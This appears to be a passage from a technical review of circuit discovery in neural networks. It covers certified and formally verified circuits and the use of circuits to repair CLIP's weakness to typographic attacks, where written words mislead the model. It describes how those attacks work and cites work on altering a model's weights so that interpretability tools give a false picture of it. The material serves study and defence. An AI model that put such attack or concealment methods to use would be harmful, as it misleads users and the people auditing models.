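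They also started from two known algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of units that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps when the team intervened on them. The network matched both algorithms perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Networks that had to learn several logic functions at once had fewer, but the decrease levelled off after four functions. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

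These counts treat circuits that differ by a single connection as separate, so the 85 circuits may not be 85 distinct mechanisms. The criterion for a circuit also covered only its final answers. Preferring the smallest circuit would shorten the list, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They acknowledge that large networks trained on complex data may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

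Whether uniqueness matters depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to predict or influence a network's behaviour may need only one circuit that works. The claim that a network recognises cars by their wheels is harder to defend if another circuit, equally good by the same tests, uses windows.

High overlap between runs is not evidence that a circuit is unique, because a deterministic search run twice on the same photographs returns the same circuit even if thousands of others would have passed the test.

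### Certified Circuits

Anani and colleagues designed Certified Circuits to guarantee that small changes to the concept dataset do not reverse decisions about which components belong to a circuit. The procedure can be added to any discovery method. It adapts randomised smoothing, the technique behind certified heat maps, by deleting images instead of adding noise to pixels.

1. Delete each image from the concept dataset at random with probability $p_{\mathrm{del}}$. With 50 photographs and a probability of 0.6, about 20 remain.
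2. Run the discovery method on the remaining images and record which components it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times with new random deletions and count how often each component gets in.
4. Keep a component if it is reliably selected with a probability above a threshold $\tau$, and reject it if it is reliably left out with a probability above $\tau$. Abstain in all other cases.

The certified circuit consists only of the components kept in the last step. A statistical test accounts for the limited number of votes and the thousands of simultaneous decisions, so that all the decisions hold jointly with 99.9% confidence. For the 3,840 channels in ResNet-101 and a threshold of 0.95, a channel needs about 980 of the 1,000 votes.

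#### The radius

The guarantee covers every dataset that differs from the original by at most

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\mathrm{del}}}\right\rfloor$$

edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one image and the brackets mean rounding down. The vision experiments used $p_{\mathrm{del}}=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$. This gives $\log 0.55/\log 0.6\approx1.17$, so the radius is 1.

The formula follows from a simple argument. Suppose someone replaces one photograph. With probability 0.6, the random deletion removes the replacement, and the remaining set is one that the original photographs could also have produced. The replacement can therefore change a channel's probability of selection by at most 0.4. If the probability was above 0.95, it stays above 0.55, which is still a majority. In general, $r$ edits have no effect with probability $p_{\mathrm{del}}^{\,r}$, and the majority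 is safe as long as

$$\tau-\big(1-p_{\mathrm{del}}^{\,r}\big)\ge\tfrac12 .$$

Solving for $r$ gives the formula. With two edits, the probability could fall from 0.95 to 0.31, so the guarantee stops at one.

The published theorem is slightly stronger than its proof supports. Under the theorem, a component that the procedure keeps or rejects would get the same result on any dataset within the radius. The proof shows only that certified majorities stay on the same side, so a new run may still return a different circuit. For example, a channel whose probability of selection drops from 0.96 to 0.56 still has a majority but no longer reaches the threshold of 0.95, so the procedure would abstain and the channel would drop out of the circuit. An edit to the dataset could also bring in a channel on which the procedure previously abstained.

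With a deletion probability of 0.6, no threshold can give a radius as large as 2. Raising the probability to 0.99, with the same threshold of 0.95, increases the radius to 59 but would keep, on average, only half a photograph out of 50. A radius of 59 would also cover replacing all 50 photographs with pictures of something else, so the certificate could only hold for decisions that hardly depend on the photographs. In the experiments, accuracy at large radii was poor with 50 photographs per class and recovered with 1,000.

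#### Size and accuracy

Anani and colleagues tested the certified circuits of ResNet-101 the same way as the ordinary ones, by measuring each circuit's accuracy on its own class. The table shows the results for certified circuits at the size that gave the highest accuracy.

| Test photographs | Accuracy | Share of channels kept |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.95 | 33.6% |
| ImageNet-C (blurred) | 0.92 | 41.6% |
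| OOD-CV (unusual settings and poses) | 0.93 | 26.9% |
| ImageNet-A (selected to fool classifiers) | 0.94 | 34.2% |
| ImageNet-O (objects outside ImageNet's classes) | 0.98 | 41.7% |

Certified circuits were smaller and more accurate than ordinary ones on all five datasets. On ImageNet, they needed less than half as many channels. But in the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the highest accuracies of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points.

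The team also built circuits by simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs, to test whether combining many searches explained all of the improvement. These circuits did better than ordinary ones but clearly worse than certified ones, so the strict threshold contributes to the gain.

As with ordinary circuits, being more accurate than the full network does not make certified circuits more faithful to it. On ImageNet-A, certified circuits must disagree with the network on at least 87% of the photographs, compared with at least 53% for ordinary circuits.

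The team also certified circuits of connections in GPT-2 small, using the integrated-gradients version of EAP. On three language tasks, these circuits matched the 100% accuracy of uncertified ones with 38% to 75% fewer connections. The radii of 42 and 50 in two of the tasks are less impressive than they look, because with 100 prompts and a deletion probability of 0.99, each search used one prompt on average. That may be enough only because the prompts share a template.

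#### Overlap between certified circuits

When Anani and colleagues repeated the procedure with 40 different random seeds, the circuits for a class had an average overlap of 0.973. This isn't directly comparable to Vi-CD's 0.6 to 0.8, because only the random deletions changed between these runs, while Vi-CD received new photographs each time. A certificate for one edit does not cover a new set of photographs.

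In a harder test, the team found circuits again on the shifted datasets and compared them with those from ImageNet. Certified circuits had a higher median overlap than ordinary ones, and their overlap varied less between classes, with the largest gains on OOD-CV and ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-O, the overlap varied a great deal for both kinds. The team made this comparison at the circuit size where certification improved accuracy the most, so the difference may be smaller at other sizes.

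Certification takes little extra time for methods that score each image separately, because a program can store the scores and combine them for each random subset. On ResNet-101, 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds per class, compared with 1.0 second for a single run. Certifying a Vi-CD circuit would require a new search for every subset, because each of Vi-CD's decisions depends on which connections it has already removed.

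### Verified circuits

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit's output stays close to the network's for every image in a region of input space. Ordinary tests compare the two only on a finite set of images.

Let $f_G$ be the full network and $f_C$ the circuit, with all components outside it fixed at chosen values $\alpha$. The circuit is input-robust around the photographs $x_1,\dots,x_k$ if

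$$\lVert f_C(z\mid\alpha)-f_G(z)\rVert\le\delta\qquad\text{whenever }\lVert z-x_j\rVert\le\varepsilon\text{ for some }j .$$

This condition compares logits, so within the region the circuit must reproduce the network's mistakes as well as its correct answers. For example, if each of the circuit's logits is within 0.9 of the network's and the network's top class leads by 2, the circuit must give the same answer.

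Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to prove the condition. A verifier is a program that checks whether any input in a given region can produce a forbidden output. They join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use the verifier to check whether the two sets of logits can differ by more than $\delta$. Verifiers can in principle answer such questions exactly for ReLU networks, but they often calculate bounds on the outputs instead, so they may fail to prove a circuit robust even when it is.

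A second guarantee, robustness to patching, makes the result depend less on the choice of replacement values. It requires the circuit to stay within $\delta$ of the network for every combination of activations outside the circuit that some image in a region could produce. To check this, the verifier gives the circuit and the network separate images and copies the outside activations from one to the other.

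#### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers often describe a circuit as minimal, but the term has several meanings. Hadad and colleagues illustrate them with a network of six units whose outputs are combined by XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. For inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, the units compute

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=0,$$

where $\oplus$ stands for XOR. The repeated terms cancel, so the network always outputs $x_2$. The table gives an example of a faithful circuit for each meaning, where faithful means that the output is correct for every input.

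| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular unit breaks the circuit | All six units |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single unit breaks it | $v_1,v_2,v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of units breaks it | $v_2,v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer units | $v_1$ |

The circuits $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2,v_4\}$ share no units, yet both are faithful, and removing any unit from either would make it unfaithful. Two searches could therefore return circuits with zero overlap and both be correct.

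A search that goes through the components once, as ACDC does, removes only $v_6$ from this network. The other five units can be removed only in groups, so the search keeps them all, whatever order it follows, although one unit would be enough.

Stronger guarantees require more checks. For a network with $n$ components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in roughly $\log n$ checks, while repeated passes find a locally minimal one in up to about $n^2$ checks. Each check may involve a proof that takes a lot of computation. Hadad and colleagues obtain stronger forms of minimality by also searching for small groups of components whose removal always breaks the circuit.

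They tested their algorithms on standard vision models from verification research. Circuits selected by testing sample images stopped matching the network under even tiny changes to the input, while the verified circuits were proven to match it throughout a small region around each image. The method does not yet scale to the other networks used in circuit research. According to Anani and colleagues, its reliance on exact verifiers limits it to small models and datasets such as handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. Each proof also covers only small changes to a particular photograph, so a proof for one crocodile picture does not extend to a picture of another crocodile.

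### Stable but wrong

A discovery method can return the same wrong circuit every time, so stability doesn't guarantee correctness. If a method selects a graffiti channel for ImageNet's freight cars, for example, it will probably do so for most random subsets of the photographs, and certification will keep the channel. Certification removes a misleading cue only if the method selects it for some subsets and not others.

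The accuracy of the certified circuits for ResNet-101 depended heavily on the scoring rule. On ImageNet-A, the circuits had an accuracy of 0.94 with 34.2% of the channels when Anani and colleagues scored channels by relevance, but 0.36 with 33.0% when they scored them by activation. Both kinds of circuit had the same certified radius and nearly the same size, so the certificate cannot be used to choose between them.

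The scores researchers use to choose between circuits can also be misleading. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size in language models. They ranked the circuits by Kullback–Leibler divergence from the full model, then tested how well each one reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts. The circuit with the lower divergence reproduced the behaviour less well in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on which of four automatic methods found the circuits.

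Some disagreement is natural, since a small change in probability can change the top answer while a larger one may not. But the replacement values also contributed, because they alter the inputs to the circuit's own components. A circuit may therefore score well because it is robust to the altered inputs, not because it matches how the model normally works. When Geng and colleagues restored selected original signals in 100 persistent cases of wrong ranking, the ranking reversed in 96. A search that relies on such a score could consistently choose the worse circuit.

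Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, showed that someone with access to an image classifier's weights can deliberately alter them so that its feature visualisations and the circuits found by pruning give a false picture of how it works, while its performance stays largely the same. Repeating the circuit search would not necessarily reveal the manipulation, because every run would examine the same altered network.

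## Using circuits to correct a model: text that misleads CLIP

CLIP can label an apple as an iPod if someone tapes a note reading "iPod" to the apple. Researchers call this a typographic attack. CLIP was trained to match photographs with captions, and its image encoder learned to recognise written words as well as objects. Some words mislead it far more than others. When Żukowska and colleagues printed large words on ImageNet photographs, an OpenCLIP model chose "orange" for 56.5% of the photographs marked "orange" and "iPod" for 38.6% of those marked "ipod", but it almost never chose "projectile".

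This error is useful for comparing heat maps with circuits, because researchers know its cause and can measure how well a repair works.

### The repair that a heat map suggests

One would expect the paper on the apple to be the brightest part of a heat map for the "iPod" logit. Evidence on this comes from maps of single attention heads rather than of the whole network. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) drew such maps in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* for a picture of a boar with a neon sign reading "cauliflower" and one of a melon with a sticker reading "pot".

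Their maps show which patches would strengthen a feature in the head's output if the head paid more attention to them. Let $a_t$ be the attention to patch $t$, and $g_t$ the strength with which that patch's content activates the feature. The patch's score is

$$a_t\Big(g_t-\sum_s a_sg_s\Big).$$

Suppose a head divides its attention equally between a patch of text with $g=4$ and a patch of melon with $g=0$. The weighted average of $g$ is 2, so the text scores 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1 and the melon scores −1.

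For some heads, these maps highlighted the text even though the attention itself was scattered. But one head's map covered "cauliflower" and missed "pot", while another's covered "pot" and only part of "cauliflower". A map from one picture can therefore miss a head that responds to text in other pictures.

Covering or blurring the piece of paper could correct the error, but the heat map alone doesn't show that the paper is misleading. In a photograph of a real iPod, the brightest region of the map might also be the product's name, which is good evidence that the object is an iPod. A program that always blurred the brightest region would often blur the object itself. Someone has to decide that the model should ignore text, and a text detector can then find the text without a heat map.

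### Pruning a text circuit for traffic lights

Rajaram and colleagues had CLIP label traffic lights in photographs as red or green. When text overlaid on the photograph named the wrong colour, CLIP gave the right answer only 3% of the time. They reasoned that CLIP combines at least two circuits for this task, one that responds to the light and one that responds to text.

The researchers searched for the text circuit with Cross-Layer Attribution, using 50 images, including ordinary ImageNet photographs with "red traffic light" or "green traffic light" written on them in random sizes, colours and positions. These photographs have little in common apart from the text. Pruning the circuit then removed 6% of the edges in CLIP's third layer and raised accuracy on the attacked photographs to 87%.

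There were only two possible answers, so a network with no information about colour would be right about half the time. CLIP's much higher accuracy shows that it could still use the colour of the light.

Rajaram and colleagues do not report the accuracy on traffic lights without text, or the effect of pruning random circuits of the same size. They tried three layers and a range of circuit sizes but don't mention using a separate set of images to choose among them, so 87% may be somewhat optimistic. All the text concerned red and green traffic lights, so the same circuit might not help with other misleading text, such as "iPod" taped to an apple.

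### Steering along a circuit's connections

Żukowska and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks. They used Vi-CD to find circuits for 13 words that often misled OpenCLIP. They then used a technique called steering, which removed one direction from the outputs of a circuit's components, instead of ablating the circuit.

For each component and patch, they averaged the difference between the normalised activations with and without text, using 160 pairs of images. This gives a direction $v$. On a new image, the method changes the activation $h$ to

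$$h'=h-\alpha\,\max(0,c)\,v,\qquad c=\frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the steering. If $h=(3,4)$ and $v=(1,0)$, then $c=3$. Steering with $\alpha=1$ gives $(0,4)$, and with $\alpha=0.5$ it gives $(1.5,4)$. If $h=(-3,4)$, nothing changes, because the activation points away from the text direction.

The table shows the results before and after steering. Attack success is the share of photographs for which the written word becomes the model's top answer.

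| Text used | Attack success | Accuracy with text | Accuracy without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Words on a border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The team chose the steering strength at which attack success fell by 90%, so that fall is not a finding, and the accuracies are more informative. For the large word, steering recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost to the attack and only slightly reduced accuracy on photographs without text. For words on a border, it recovered less than half of the lost accuracy and reduced accuracy on photographs without text by seven percentage points.

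The attack success rates before steering are hard to reconcile with another table in the same paper. For the 12 words with detailed results, that table gives average rates of 39% for large text, 61% for small text and 67% for borders. In the steering results, the rate before steering is about 39% for all three. The team may have derived the steering directions from all three kinds of text but tested them only on large text. If so, the last two rows of the steering results don't show how well steering works against small text or borders.

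#### Random connections

For comparison, the team steered the same number of random connections. This lowered accuracy about as much as steering the circuit did but reduced attack success much less. When the random connections came from outside the circuit, strong steering up to the middle layers sometimes made the attacks more successful. The choice of connections therefore matters for this kind of edit.

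#### Captions with dangerous words

The retrieval test put the misleading words in the captions instead. The model had to find the right caption for a photograph, and some of the candidates in the benchmark, RoCOCO, contained inserted words for weapons and other dangers. Before steering, an altered caption ranked among the top results for 11.68% of the harmless photographs.

The team steered the image encoder with its circuits for the classes assault rifle, revolver and rifle.

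| Circuit | Altered captions, circuit steered | Altered captions, random connections steered | Right caption first, circuit steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault rifle | 5.15% | 9.09% | 42.36% |
| Revolver | 5.69% | 9.23% | 42.01% |
| Rifle | 4.86% | 8.79% | 43.47% |

The unsteered model ranked the right caption first for 40.42% of the photographs, so steering did not harm retrieval by this measure. But the control, which used random connections, produced about 40% of the reduction in errors, so not all of the reduction is evidence for the weapon circuits. The results also cover the test photographs as a whole, so they do not show whether the steered model could still find the right caption for a photograph of a real rifle, where removing the weapon direction would probably do the most harm.

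### Dyslexify

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that pass information about text to the class token, the vector from which CLIP computes its answer. They first trained linear classifiers on this vector after every layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the written word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. Because attention blocks added information about the word and MLP blocks tended to reduce it, the team searched only among attention heads.

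They ranked the heads using 10,000 photographs with text added at the bottom. A head's score is the fraction of the class token's attention to image patches that falls on those with text. If the class token gives 0.6 of its attention to itself, 0.3 to patches with text and 0.1 to other patches, the score is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

The search then goes through the heads from the highest score down. It adds a head to the circuit if ablating it improves accuracy on attacked photographs, and skips it otherwise. It stops when accuracy on ordinary photographs has fallen by one percentage point or when it has skipped ten heads in a row. The circuit contains 8 of the 144 heads in ViT-B and between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads in the larger models. The repair sets each circuit head's contribution to the class token to zero and leaves its contributions to the patches unchanged.

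Hufe and colleagues also tried using a text detector to find the words in each photograph and then blurring them, which is the repair a heat map would suggest. The table shows accuracy on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes.

| Model | No text added | Text added | Heads ablated | Text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.4% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 79.8% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
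| ViT-H | 83.7% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 83.2% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

Blurring worked better in every model, with the largest difference in ViT-G. It also changed accuracy on the photographs without added text by at most 0.3 points. Hufe and colleagues point out that the detector has to process every new image, whereas they need to find the heads only once. They also note that blurring gives no insight into the network. But the circuit has no clear advantage here for someone who only wants correct labels. The test somewhat favoured the detector, because all the added text was in three common printed fonts.

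On three smaller collections, mostly photographs of objects with sticky notes, ablating the heads raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points. The team also tried the method on a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions. On one set of images, added text lowered its accuracy at detecting melanoma from 84.1% to 62.1%, and ablating the heads raised it back to 81.4%.

Predictably, the repair also makes the models worse at reading. Accuracy on a test of recognising words in photographs fell by 8 to 30 points, depending on the model and the number of possible words. ViT-B dropped from 55.5% to 25.0% with the shorter word lists. Hufe and colleagues recommend these models only where misleading text is a greater risk than losing the ability to read.

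#### Selecting heads by attribution

A head can attend to text without passing on information about it, so Liu and colleagues selected heads by attribution instead of attention. They trained a transcoder that breaks each head's output into features, then computed how much of each feature's attribution fell on text. Their method uses attribution maps inside the network to find the parts of a circuit.

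The method was tested on five CLIP models, using photographs to which image-editing software had added text, such as neon signs and billboards. It raised average accuracy from 57.7% to 76.7%, compared with 71.4% for Dyslexify. The transcoder may not be essential, because in two models, ranking the heads directly by the share of their gradient attribution that fell on text was a better guide to which heads mattered than the transcoder's attribution scores.

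### Whether a successful repair confirms the circuit

Steering can correct an error without changing its cause. Its effects therefore don't necessarily confirm that the circuits capture real mechanisms, although Żukowska and colleagues think they do.

Suppose the apple's shape contributes 3 to the logit for "apple" and the word on the paper contributes 5 to the logit for "iPod". Removing the text contribution makes "apple" the top answer. Doubling the shape's contribution to 6 also does this, although the shape played no part in producing the error. The misread schipperke is a similar case, since doubling units associated with the breed raised the breed's logit. One could distinguish the two edits by testing the model on a sheet of paper that reads "iPod", with no apple in view. Only removing the text contribution would change the answer.

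#### Evidence from language models

Research on language models had already cast doubt on whether locating a behaviour helps in editing it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examined causal tracing, a method that restores clean activations in a corrupted run to find where a model stores a fact. The tracing results were no help in choosing which MLP layer to edit when replacing an old fact with a new one. For one of the other editing tasks, the results were related to success, but the choice of layer alone predicted success far better.

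Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the reverse inference, that a successful edit shows where in a model a behavior is located. They repeated an earlier experiment that selected the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in the language model Alpaca-7B, whose activations best distinguished true from false answers. Adding a fixed direction to the output of these heads made the model more truthful. The same procedure at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This difference looks like strong evidence that the selected heads are special.

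Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed directions with edits trained to make true answers more likely and false ones less likely. At the selected heads, and often at random ones, the trained edits worked about as well as training the whole model for the same goal. Wang and Veitch also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these single-head edits matched the fully trained model, though none of the five heads had stood out in the original selection. The random heads had failed in the first test because the fixed directions were poorly suited to them.

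This result matters for Vi-CD's random controls, which also use a fixed method to set the steering direction. That method may work better on the circuit's connections than on others. Training the best possible edit for random connections would be a harder test. If that edit stopped the attacks as well as steering the circuit does, the success of steering would not be evidence for the circuit's location.

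Ablation is less prone to this problem because it doesn't train a direction. Setting a head to zero can remove information but cannot add a new answer. There is still some freedom in choosing which heads to ablate. Dyslexify adds heads to the set it ablates because removing them improves accuracy under attack, so the improvement is partly a result of the selection. The repair generalises to new collections of photographs, but a search restricted to other heads might also find a repair.

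#### How well random heads work

As a control, Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of heads from the later layers of each of their five models. Each random set was the same size as one of their selected sets. Ablating a random set changed accuracy under attack by an average of −5.1 to +7.9 points, depending on the model, and usually lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs much more than ablating the selected heads did.

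In the largest model, the best random set raised accuracy by 12.6 points, almost as much as the selected heads, which raised it by 12.8. In the other four models, the selected heads beat the best random set by between 2 and 7 points. Comparing with a single random set is not enough, because a researcher who tested only the best one in the largest model would have found a successful repair and might have drawn the wrong conclusion about where CLIP processes text.

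In an experiment with Gemma 3, a model that answers questions about images, the selected heads improved accuracy by only about one percentage point, and on the easier attacks a random set of heads did essentially as well.

#### Predictions beyond the repair

Two other results are better evidence for the text circuits than the repairs are. If the heads in Dyslexify carry text, ablating them should make CLIP worse at reading, which it did. Strengthening their influence should also make attacks more effective. Hufe and colleagues tested this by setting the share of attention that the class token gives to itself in these heads. A high share let little information from the patches reach the class token and weakened the attacks, while a low share strengthened them. Doubling the apple's shape in the invented example would pass neither test.

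One head in ViT-B also attended more to patches in some ordinary ImageNet photographs than in others. In those photographs, the team found watermarks and copyright notices that had not been added for the experiment.

Vi-CD's circuits also have some separate support, because the search tests whether a circuit is sufficient for the attack, which steering does not test.

The name "text circuit" may be too specific. Liu and colleagues replaced real words with scrambled letter shapes and got almost the same ranking of heads in ViT-B, so the heads apparently respond to the look of writing rather than to readable words. A plain border without writing also predicted which heads mattered nearly as well as real text did, though it predicted this poorly in ViT-H. Some heads in ViT-B, the smaller model, may therefore respond to borders in general.

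Dyslexify's circuit also covers only the last part of the process, in which text reaches the class token. It does not explain how the network recognises letters in the patches, and the repair leaves the text information there. Systems such as LLaVA, which answers questions about images, use CLIP's patch vectors, so Hufe and colleagues warn that text could still mislead these systems after the repair.
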